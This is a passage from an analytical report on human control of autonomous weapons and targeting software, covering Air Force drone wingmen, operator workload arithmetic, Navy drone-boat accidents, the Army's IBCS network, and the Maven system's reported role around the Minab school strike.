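Supporters of searching drones answer that people can exercise judgment before launch. Deveraux proposes a checklist that sets the drone's flight path, the area where it may attack and how long it may operate without human contact. Commanders could also limit the drone to certain types of target. An air-defence system or a tracked vehicle is harder to confuse with civilian traffic than a truck, though Deveraux warns that allowing only such targets would make the weapons less useful. He cites a 2018 American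 paper that compares an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire on the same area. The comparison works best where everything inside the boundary is a lawful target.

Carey's version divides the battlefield into cells:

1. Testers rate how reliably each drone can recognise a given class of target.
2. A commander classifies each cell by risk and sets the most autonomy a drone may use there, and for how long.
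3. The crew load the map and times before launch.
4. The drone changes mode as it crosses a boundary or when a time limit expires, using its own clock and navigation.

A drone might search freely over empty enemy ground but need an operator's approval near a hospital. When a permission expired, the drone would return to its most restrictive mode. Investigators could later check who had approved the permissions for an area and on what information.

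Navigation errors shrink the usable area. Suppose a cell is a square with two-kilometre sides, and jamming can put the drone's estimate of its position off by up to 500 metres. To be certain of staying inside, the drone must keep its estimated position at least 500 metres from every edge. That leaves a square with one-kilometre sides, a quarter of the original area. Carey would bar a drone from operating autonomously in a cell if the drone's position were too uncertain.

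The map can also go out of date. Carey objects to relying only on instructions for each drone, partly because nobody can change them in flight without a link, but the same is true of his map. If a friendly platoon enters an "empty" cell after launch, the drone's map will still show that cell as empty. Short time limits reduce this danger but don't remove it, because a platoon can cross a boundary in minutes. They also leave the drone less time to find a target.

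Target limits depend on how well the drone recognises objects. A cell that is safe for attacks on tracked vehicles may be very dangerous for attacks on "vehicles", judging by the Velykyi Burluk case. Even a well-drawn limit doesn't identify which tank belongs to the formation the commander chose, so the software still makes that choice. The limit reduces the harm a wrong choice can do.

Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome maps drafted by machines if people make the final decisions. He thinks people could review cells at a manageable pace. But a fast-moving battle could require many cells to be remapped at once, and a commander who approved them in bulk would give each cell no more thought than the hurried operator gives each target.

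## Crewed aircraft and boats working with autonomous ones

A pilot can supervise an autonomous weapon in flight from another aircraft nearby. A pilot a few miles from a drone needs a much shorter radio link than an operator on the ground, and a short link is usually harder to jam. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that carry missiles and fly with piloted fighters, make this possible. But the pilot must also fly their own aircraft, whose cockpit and radios are often decades older than the drone's software. The US Navy has also had trouble adding autonomy software to boats, and its tests off California in the summer of 2025 led to two accidents.

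### The two jets at the end of 2026

The Air Force chose two drone wingmen, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, for production on 16 June 2026, according to MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*. Its stated goal in June was more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September it was planning for at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026).

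For most of the year, fighter pilots did not direct these drones. C4ISRNET (2026) reported in February that the YFQ-42A had followed a ground operator's commands for more than four hours on its first semi-autonomous mission. Both types flew beside crewed fighters over the summer, but *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) described actual teaming trials as still to come. In the first trial, in early October, an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to one YFQ-44A. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

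In November several of the drones flew in formation and practised air combat beyond visual range. They used Shield AI's autonomy software, Hivemind (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

Both types have also fired an AIM-120, the missile that piloted fighters carry. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the YFQ-44A did so in July and the YFQ-42A in November. The tests used real missiles against digital targets, so they provide good evidence that the drones can launch a missile on command, but almost none that a pilot can use a drone's data to tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy, the task that the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg got wrong.

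Emerald Flag, in Florida in December 2026, is the first large exercise to bring the uncrewed YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A together with older and newer crewed fighters, according to *Τα μη επανδρωμένα μαχητικά YFQ-42A και YFQ-44A της USAF* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). The public may not learn much from it about how well pilots cope, because the Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release only limited details.

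### Who authorises a shot

The Air Force made its clearest statement on human control with the July missile test. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (U.S. Air Force) promises that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons". Only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, and that operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". This would put a person in the loop for every shot. The promise goes further than an Air Force statement that Breaking Defense (2026) quoted in February, which reserved release decisions for people "throughout development and testing" and did not mention combat.

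The July announcement also quotes General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes, as saying the drones could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Whether this fits the promise depends on what pilots can set as a parameter.

Suppose the pilot selects one hostile track, approves an attack on it and sets a maximum range. The software then manoeuvres the drone into position and releases the missile. The pilot has chosen the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. Now suppose the pilot approves attacks on any hostile aircraft in a certain block of sky for the next five minutes. The pilot has still made a decision about releasing weapons, but the software selects each target, so the drone would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. The Air Force calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous" in the same announcement, which favours the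 first reading, though White's phrase would allow either.

Keeping the promise of control at all times would also mean a drone could not start a new attack after losing its link, because no operator could approve one.

### Pilot, software and ground operator

In Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, Timothy Helfrich, an Air Force official on the programme, divides the software into two parts. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy directs it as a weapon system and carries out tactics.

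| Person or software | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Fighter pilot | The drone's task and, when the pilot is the operator, whether it fires |
| Ground operator | The same, when no fighter pilot has control |
| Mission autonomy | How to carry out the task, including route, formation and tactics |
| Flight autonomy | How to move the controls without losing the aircraft |

A pilot's orders to a drone can be broad. In a test described in General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*, an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20, an older drone that the company uses as a stand-in. The pilot changed the drone's waypoints and ordered it to manoeuvre, but also assigned it tasks such as patrolling or engaging an airborne threat. An order to engage a threat leaves far more decisions to the software than a new waypoint does, including when to turn away.

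The Air Force separated the autonomy that handles tactics from safety-critical flight controls so that it could update or replace the tactics without touching the controls. The YFQ-44A has already flown with two autonomy systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. The separation should speed up development and make the service less dependent on one supplier, but it also means that two drones that look identical may behave differently. A pilot who has learned how one system reacts to an enemy radar may wrongly expect the other to react the same way.

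Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which is working out how to use these aircraft. He compares teaching mission autonomy to training a student pilot, who learns to hold position and avoid traffic before learning tactics. The comparison is a sensible guide to the order of testing, but it is less helpful for deciding how far to trust the drone afterwards, because software, unlike a student, can change overnight.

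Jensen, who flew remotely piloted aircraft, recalls in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* that the unit began with just him and an F-35 pilot. Operating the drones takes both kinds of experience, because control may pass between the ground and the cockpit during a flight. At each handover, two people may give conflicting orders, or each may believe the other is watching. According to Hawley, an officer who didn't know or had forgotten which mode a Patriot battery was in set off a launch with a routine order in 2003. A pilot who takes over a drone without learning what the last operator allowed it to attack could make a similar mistake.

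The supervising pilot may be far from the autonomous aircraft. In May 2026, according to MOAA, General Atomics announced that an F-35 had controlled an MQ-20 over a low-orbit satellite link. Such a link lets the pilot control aircraft farther away but loses the advantage of a short link.

### Fitting the controls into an older fighter

The Air Force will first pair the drones with the F-22, a single-seat fighter that entered service in 2005. It is considering the F-16, F-15E, F-15EX and F-35A for later. Designers built the F-22's data link to communicate with other F-22s, not to direct drones, so engineers had to add equipment for the MQ-20 tests. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes a tablet for the pilot and a computing module that makes it easier to load new software. The same test used new tactical data links and software-defined radios,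 according to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*.

The tablet avoids an expensive cockpit redesign, and the manufacturer can move it to other aircraft. A Lockheed Martin executive called the controls "simple and intuitive". But to use the tablet, a pilot must look down and take a hand off the throttle or stick, which is easy on a long patrol but much harder while dodging a missile.

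The data link limits what the pilot can check. If it carries only the drone's position and a labelled track, the pilot sees the word "hostile" but not the radar or camera data behind it. The pilot's approval then depends on the label, as it did for the captain of the USS Gettysburg. A faster link could carry more of the evidence, but the pilot would need time to examine it.

An enemy may detect a stealth fighter's radio transmissions. A pilot who wants to stay hidden therefore has a good reason to contact the drones as rarely as possible, which leaves more decisions to their software.

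Older aircraft can also control drones. In one training scenario, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones, according to the U.S. Air Force. The F-15E's weapons officer, who sits in a second seat, could take over the drones while the pilot flies, but an F-16C pilot has to do both alone.

### How many drones one person can manage

Engineers have a standard estimate of how many vehicles one person can manage, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich developed it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). It uses the time a vehicle can safely be left alone, called neglect time, and the time each intervention takes:

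**Number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ intervention time + 1**

Suppose each drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's time. While one drone flies alone, the pilot can attend to four others, so the total is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. If the pilot must also approve a shot, and each drone then needs 45 seconds, the total falls to 60 ÷ 45 + 1 ≈ 2.3, so the pilot can manage two drones.

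The formula makes several generous assumptions:

- The vehicles are alike and work independently.
- They need attention at evenly spaced times, so none has to wait.
- The operator notices each need at once and switches vehicles without losing time.
- The operator has no other work.

The last assumption is plainly false for a fighter pilot. Even an operator at a desk would have no spare time under the formula, because five drones that each need 15 seconds of attention in every 75 take up all 75.

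In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested how busy an operator can be. They had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, redirecting them in flight to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly. The researchers suggested that performance starts to suffer once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

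The table applies that limit to the example. The last column instead assumes, for illustration, that flying the fighter takes half the pilot's time.

| Time per intervention | Formula alone | Busy at most 70% of the time | Half the time spent flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 5 drones | 3 drones | 2 drones |
| 45 seconds | 2 drones | 1 drone | 1 drone |

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) examined the assumption that no drone waits for its operator by adding three kinds of delay. A drone may wait while the operator finishes with another one, while the operator works out what it is doing, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. In their simulation, these delays cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of failure to notice. Capacity still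 fell by 36 per cent with highly automated software that acted unless the operator objected. Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop therefore reduces the work of supervision by less than one might expect.

Both experiments used simulations, and neither asked anyone to fly a fighter at the same time, so they probably overstate what a pilot could manage. But autonomy software has improved a great deal since 2008, which lets each vehicle run longer without a person's attention. The missile experiment also shows that people can supervise a dozen vehicles if each one needs little help.

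But better flying doesn't shorten the time a person needs to judge a target. If each approval took 45 seconds, the drones would have to manage alone for three minutes instead of one for the formula to give five again. A force could also reach five by cutting approvals to 15 seconds, but it would gain the extra drones by weakening the human judgment that the Air Force promises to preserve.

Averages also don't show what happens at the worst moments. An enemy raid may cause two drones to request approval at once, and the second must wait 45 seconds. If that drone and an enemy aircraft are approaching each other at a combined 600 metres per second, they will be 27 kilometres closer by the time the pilot looks at the request. The pilot may then feel obliged to approve the request at a glance.

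Hepworth and colleagues warn that a high ratio of robots to people adds to the strain of combat, and that casualties can leave a soldier with more robots to direct. The same could happen in the air. If two F-22 pilots direct two drones each and one pilot has to turn back, the other may suddenly have four. Planners who set the ratio at the most a pilot can handle on a normal day leave no margin for this.

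### Two drone boat accidents off California

In the Navy's accidents, the immediate danger came from a moving boat rather than a weapon. On 23 June 2025, a crewed support boat was towing an uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* gives the location as Channel Islands Harbor Marina. DefenseScoop, which first reported the accident, said emergency responders recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

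A few weeks later, the Navy held a test to show off the Pentagon's leading drone boats. One stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. David Jeans of Reuters revealed the collision that August and obtained video of it. Saronic made one of the two boats that collided and BlackSea made the other, according to The Maritime Executive (2025).

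A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The public evidence for the two kinds of fault is uneven.

| Kind of fault | Capsizing in June | Collision in July |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Reported, but without details | One boat stalled, and officials were working on a software glitch |
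| Operator error | An inadvertent command reportedly started the engine | Reported, but without details |
| Between the boat's controls and added autonomy software | Reported, but without details | Reported, but without details |

The "inadvertent command" could have come from a person pressing the wrong button or from software. In the collision, the moving boat may have failed to detect the stalled one, or its operators may have failed to stop it. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so the account of the causes depends heavily on one anonymous source.

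Communication faults are plausible because several organisations supply the parts of a drone boat. The U.S. Navy fits BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) with standard enclosures for computers and radios, and is developing both government and commercial autonomy software for it. If a crew puts the autonomy software on standby before a tow but the engine controller still accepts throttle commands, the boat can accelerate even though each part works as its designers intended. Testing either part alone would not reveal the problem. This is only a possible explanation of the June accident. The Air Force's separation of flight and mission autonomy creates a similar boundary between programs, so engineers will have to test the two together each time they replace the mission software.

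The captain of the support boat did not control the drone's engine and, as far as anyone has reported, had no way to stop it. A switch that physically disconnected the engine before a tow would have protected the captain whether the command came from a person, a program or a mismatch between programs. In the July test, a rule that every boat stops when one stalls might have prevented the collision. It would also have given the people diagnosing the glitch time to work on the stalled boat without neglecting the others.

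After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, according to two of Jeans's sources. L3Harris supplied autonomy software for some of the boats and said it stood behind the product's safety. The pause does not show that the software caused either accident. Four people also said that the Navy office that buys drone boats was under review after a series of setbacks, and that the Navy might restructure or close it. The Navy had already dismissed the office's leader, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, after its inspector general upheld a complaint against him, so his dismissal is not evidence that the Navy was responding to the collision.

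The purchases continued. BlackSea was building dozens of GARCs a month, and about a week before Reuters reported the collision, the office under review began accepting proposals for larger uncrewed vessels that could carry out strikes.

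## Command software that connects older sensors and weapons

New software can change who controls an old missile without anyone altering the missile. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects radars and launchers designed as separate systems. Soldiers in one place can use it to fire a launcher somewhere else at a target found by a third unit's radar. The Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, helps staff find and propose targets on the ground, which ships and aircraft then attack with conventional weapons. In both cases a person can approve every shot, but that person relies on a picture that software has assembled from other people's data.

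### An engagement spread across three units

The Army began developing Patriot in the 1960s and activated the first battalion in 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). Other air defence systems had their own radars and launchers. Defense.info's *IBCS at the Crossroads* (2026) says IBCS came about because people in the Army recognised that such separate systems could not meet the threats emerging in the 2010s.

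DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, from the Pentagon's weapons testing office, describes the main parts of IBCS. Interface kits connect adapted Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and Sentinel surveillance radars to one network. Soldiers watch the tracks and direct the radars and weapons from engagement operations centres. In a hypothetical attack on an air base by a low-flying cruise missile, the work might go as follows:

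1. Unit A's Sentinel radar detects the missile behind a ridge. Unit C has a Patriot launcher beside the base, but the ridge blocks its own radar.
2. The software compares reports from all the radars, works out which ones describe the same object and shows a single track.
3. Operators in Unit B's operations centre check the track's movement, IFF replies and known flights, and identify it as hostile.
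4. The software calculates which launchers could reach the missile and recommends Unit C's.
5. An operator in Unit B approves the shot, and Unit C's launcher fires.
6. The interceptor flies towards a predicted meeting point and finds the missile with its own seeker.

A self-contained battery in Unit C's position would have to wait for the missile to clear the ridge. If the ridge is 10 kilometres away and the missile flies at 250 metres per second, the crew would have 40 seconds to respond. If the Sentinel detects the missile 40 kilometres out, the operators have 160 seconds, and they can use some of that time to check that it isn't a friendly aircraft.

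Even before IBCS, the two soldiers in the van chose a Patriot launcher's targets, not the soldiers at the launcher. Launcher crews still position, load and repair the launcher, which affects whether it is ready to fire. They could prevent a bad shot by taking it out of action, but that would also prevent every good one. IBCS changes more for the battery's operators, who used to direct one radar and its launchers. Now people in another unit may identify the target and approve the shot.

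### Flight tests and official doubts

The public test reports come from the manufacturer, the Army and DOT&E. *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (Northrop Grumman, 2025) describes an engagement in August 2025, and *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) describes another that October. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* covers the first operational test.

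| Date | Test | Public result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to October 2022 | Initial operational test, with three missile flights | DOT&E classified its findings and told the Army to correct deficiencies | DOT&E |
| November 2023 | Joint test with a new radar | Inadequate for judging effectiveness, because the radar's simulation was immature | DOT&E |
| August 2025 | Missile flight with early production hardware | A Patriot interceptor defeated one simulated air target | Northrop Grumman |
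| June 2025 to early 2026 (planned end) | Follow-on operational test | Simulation faults delayed the start and then the assessment | DOT&E |
| 2 October 2025 | Last missile flight of the follow-on test | Success against two manoeuvring cruise missiles | Pierce |

ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025) repeats the maker's claim that IBCS has succeeded in all 32 of its flight tests since 2015. This is good evidence that the connected parts can hit a target together. But even if the tests were independent and alike, 32 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The tests also provide little evidence about misidentification, which can be disastrous even when as rare as it was for Patriot in 2003.

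The Army needs simulation because it can't fill a test range with dozens of ballistic missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. The simulated phase, which caused the delays, could show testers how the software and its operators handle a crowded sky. DOT&E said it would classify its report on the follow-on test too, so the public may never learn whether the Army fixed the earlier deficiencies.

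The Army approved full-rate production of IBCS in April 2023. By March 2025, IBCS hardware was on a ship to a Patriot battalion in Europe (Judson, 2025). The follow-on test, which was supposed to inform decisions about fielding IBCS there and in the Pacific, did not begin until that June.

A new battalion for Guam will combine Patriot, IBCS, a new radar called LTAMDS and launchers for use against cruise missiles and drones, according to Army Times (2025). Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in August, in *New Patriot Battalion To Bolster Guam's Defenses Within Months*, that the battalion was due within months. But DOT&E found the radar "not currently suitable" because prototypes broke down too often in 2024 and took too long to set up and move. Testers also lacked valid simulations to judge how well the radar worked against ballistic missiles.

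Poland is further along. It received IBCS for its own Patriots in 2023. Zona Militar reports that Poland's fire units were able to work separately starting in December 2024 and fired their first live missile in September 2025. Poland declared the system fully operational in December 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system* (2025). Defence24 puts the planned force at eight batteries with 64 launchers, most of them due in 2026 and 2027.

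### One shared picture or three separate ones

A shared picture would have helped the isolated Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003. It also spares units from arguing over whether two tracks are the same aircraft. But an error in a shared track reaches every unit.

Suppose three batteries defend the same area, and each mistakes one friendly aircraft in 100 for a missile. This rate is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

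| | Three separate pictures | One shared picture |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one battery misidentifies an aircraft | 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% | 1% |
| Chance that the other two both have it right when one is wrong | 0.99² ≈ 98% | 0% |

If any battery may fire on its own judgment, sharing one picture removes two thirds of the dangerous mistakes, even before counting the benefit of better data. If the batteries must agree before firing, separate pictures are much safer, because all three would be wrong about only one aircraft in a million. Commanders lose this protection if they treat three crews reading the same label as three independent confirmations.

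The real figures would lie somewhere in between. Separate radars can make the same error, as two Patriots may have done before the F/A-18 shootdown. A network can show each radar's evidence beside the combined track. An operator could then see, for example, that evidence from only one of four radars supports the label "missile". Showing this evidence would also help when the software fails to match an IFF reply to a track, as happened on Gettysburg.

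### How Maven puts targets in front of people

Maven combines surveillance and intelligence data in one program. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. That speed can help a force hit a mobile missile launcher before it drives away.

The US military used Maven in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Decoder reports that Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports, more cautiously, that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an officer may turn a point of interest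 into a target. Neither report gives the number of suggested targets that the military attacked.

A person can approve every strike in such a system and still have little influence over the outcome. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and ten officers each spend 12 hours reviewing them, which gives them 7.2 minutes per target. If comparing old and new satellite images takes 30 minutes, they can do it for only 240 targets, and the order of the list may determine which ones. The officers must delay the other 760 or approve them without that check. They also can't consider a target that the software never showed them.

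Reviewers in the real campaign appear to have had too much to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, says staff reportedly added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war. Some of the intelligence was several years old.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Air Force Times reports that UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016.

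| Question | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whose weapon hit the school? | Almost certainly an American one. A preliminary military inquiry reached the same conclusion |
| Why was the school a target? | The inquiry's preliminary answer is outdated target data |
| Did staff bypass warnings? | Unnamed sources say so, but the Pentagon has published no findings |
| Did anyone compare recent satellite images? | Not established |
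| Did Maven or Claude propose the school? | Not established |

Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy has carried since the 1980s. Video shows one hitting the naval base that day, and experts found images of fragments consistent with Tomahawk parts. No other country in the war is known to use the missile. A Tomahawk flies to a location people have programmed, so the mistake was probably choosing the school as a target, and closer human control of the missile in flight would not have corrected it.

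The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, which still listed the building as a naval facility. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the military's target-development platform carried alerts to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency".

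These accounts are compatible, because an alert can warn that a record is old without showing that the building is now a school. If both are right, one piece of software failed to pass on a correction, and people overrode a useful warning from another, which is the opposite of automation bias.

Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role. These accounts are reasonable evidence against the simplest theory, that Claude misidentified the school as a naval base. But officials have an interest in defending a system they still use, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats the role of AI as an open question.

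Software could also have contributed without proposing the school as a target. If Maven let planners prepare far more strikes in a day, they may have relied more on old records and had less time to check each one. That would explain why someone bypassed the alerts, but nobody has shown that this happened. A deadline from senior commanders could have had the same effect without Maven.

The full investigation might settle this. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that the military opened it in March and that lawmakers demanded its findings in July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until at least 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have published them since. Human Rights Watch's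 *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence already shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument does not depend on whether AI had any part in the strike.

### What an approver can check

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a hypothetical case in which an Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide on a target that an ally's software recommends with a confidence of 0.94. In this scenario, the ally's staff spent 16 hours studying the target, and the commander's lawyer has 30 seconds to give advice.

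If that confidence score is accurate, about six in every 100 such recommendations will be wrong. But the score may not account for errors in the underlying records. For example, a building could match its entry in a target database perfectly even though it has since become a school.

The Cove proposes that the operator read out the confidence score, the model and the source of the data before each approval. A second person would have to approve riskier strikes, and the lawyer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. The lawyer's question is the most useful of these checks because it requires a reason other than the AI's recommendation. The essay's suggested warning flags cover allied recommendations, recent software updates and doubtful training data, but not the age of the intelligence, which was the reported problem at Minab. A system could show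 the date of the latest image beside each target. It could also refuse approval if the image were too old, because a warning that staff can dismiss is not enough if CNN's sources are right.

*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) recommends "management by consent", with a human in the loop, over "management by exception", with a human on the loop. Cowen and Williams would also require operators to question the machine's plan and consider alternatives. They make an exception when there is almost no time.

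Their exception applies to IBCS much more often than to Maven. Defenders can't delay an incoming missile, so faster software gives them more time to think. A building will usually still be there tomorrow, and the deadline for striking it often comes from the attacker's own plan. Commanders may have good reasons for that plan, such as hitting many bases before the enemy can disperse its forces. But they can use the hours Maven saves to check targets instead of striking more of them.

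### Rules written for one weapon at a time

A Tomahawk or Patriot missile still counts as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 when an operator selects a target that software suggested. Reviewers could find nothing wrong with the missile even if the main risk lay in a database or a ranked list. CSIS's proposal to treat target-selection software as a weapon system would cover some of these risks. But testing that software alone might not have revealed that an analyst's note was in a different tool.

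Software can also change faster than weapons. The Cove asks whether a targeting aid needs a new legal review whenever its developers update, retrain or replace the underlying model. It notes that the US government moved to end Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February 2026, the day before the war began. A different model could change which targets officers see first, even if the ships and their missiles stay the same.

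With IBCS, the control mode may depend on a setting in an operations centre miles from the launcher. If that centre stopped requiring approval for each shot, human control of every launcher it directed could change from in the loop to on the loop at once. A safety review of one launcher would not show which setting was in use.

Testing also requires connecting parts that were built separately. According to DOT&E, the Army's joint tests in 2023 and 2024 relied heavily on simulations that separate weapons programmes had built for themselves. Testers had to approve each simulation and then make them all work together. In 2023, the new radar's unfinished simulation alone prevented a judgment on the whole network's effectiveness.

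## How unforeseen interactions between systems arise

An unforeseen interaction is an effect of one system on another that their designers and operators did not anticipate. Such interactions can cause a mixed force to fail even when every part of it has passed its own tests. Accidents since the 1980s suggest five main kinds, each of which requires a different remedy.

### Five kinds of interaction

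| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| One system's output triggers another | Chaff from USS Missouri set off the Phalanx gun on USS Jarrett in 1991 |
| Shared data carry a wrong identity | In 2003 a Patriot battery told its battalion that an F/A-18 was an Iraqi missile |
| Old and new code rest on different assumptions | By Skeel's account, half-updated timing code made a Patriot battery lose a Scud in 1991 |
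| Operators misjudge which mode or sensor is working | By Hawley's account, an order to ready the launchers made a Patriot battery fire in 2003 |
| One fault removes several safeguards | On USS Gettysburg in 2024, a late IFF reply could mislead the crew and also defeat an automatic check |

One accident can involve several of these causes. The F/A-18 shootdown may have combined a false target, a shared label and a misjudged mode, and removing any one of the three might have saved the pilot.

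Confusion over modes also contributed to the US Navy's deadliest accident in four decades. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. *Machine Failing* reports that about an hour earlier the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode. He had grown used to this mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. But it removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations take over the steering. The crew lost track of which station controlled each propeller's thrust, and the ship suddenly turned to port. A Navy review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on sailors skilled with older equipment.

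### Too many combinations to test

Suppose a task force has 12 systems that can affect one another. They form 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs. If each system has three control modes, the force has 3¹² = 531,441 joint settings. Testing them all at a rate of one an hour, day and night, would take more than 60 years.

Testers can find faults that involve only two systems much faster. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of modes, for a total of 594. One run with all 12 systems switched on covers 66 of these combinations, one for each pair, so a few dozen well-chosen runs could cover them all. But some accidents happen only when more than two systems interact. According to Captain Rogers's account of the Vincennes shootdown, the confusion over track numbers involved four ships and an attack aircraft.

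Some faults depend on time or place as well as settings. The fault at Dhahran appeared only after hours of continuous running. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computers shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed what the software would do there, although the line's location was well known.

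Even a single program is hard to test thoroughly. According to CNAS, rigorous testing has in some cases cut errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35's 20 million lines would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA eliminated known errors from the space shuttle's software, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers checked them.

Ruling out rare errors also takes many trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon misidentifies no more than one friendly aircraft in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a mistake. A weapon that met this standard could still make about 100 mistakes in a million encounters, and the Defense Science Board thought there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot in 2003.

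Commanders can reduce the number of combinations by restricting modes. If they allow each of the 12 systems only two modes, the number falls to 4,096. If they let only three systems switch among three modes and keep each of the other nine in a single mode, it falls to 27. Crews would lose some freedom to respond to surprises, but testers could try all 27 combinations in about a day.

### When a second check adds little

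A force may add a person to catch the mistakes that testing missed. How much this helps depends largely on whether the person has information that the machine lacks. The illustrative figures below assume that software misclassifies 1 per cent of 10,000 tracks.

| Check | Errors that remain | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1% |
| An independent checker who misses a tenth of the errors | 10 | 0.1% |
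| A checker who sees the same bad data and misses nine tenths | 90 | 0.9% |
| Two checkers who see the same bad data and each miss nine tenths | 81 | 0.81% |

The last row is probably too favorable, because the second checker may treat the first one's agreement as further evidence. The arithmetic also leaves out correct answers that a checker might wrongly reject.

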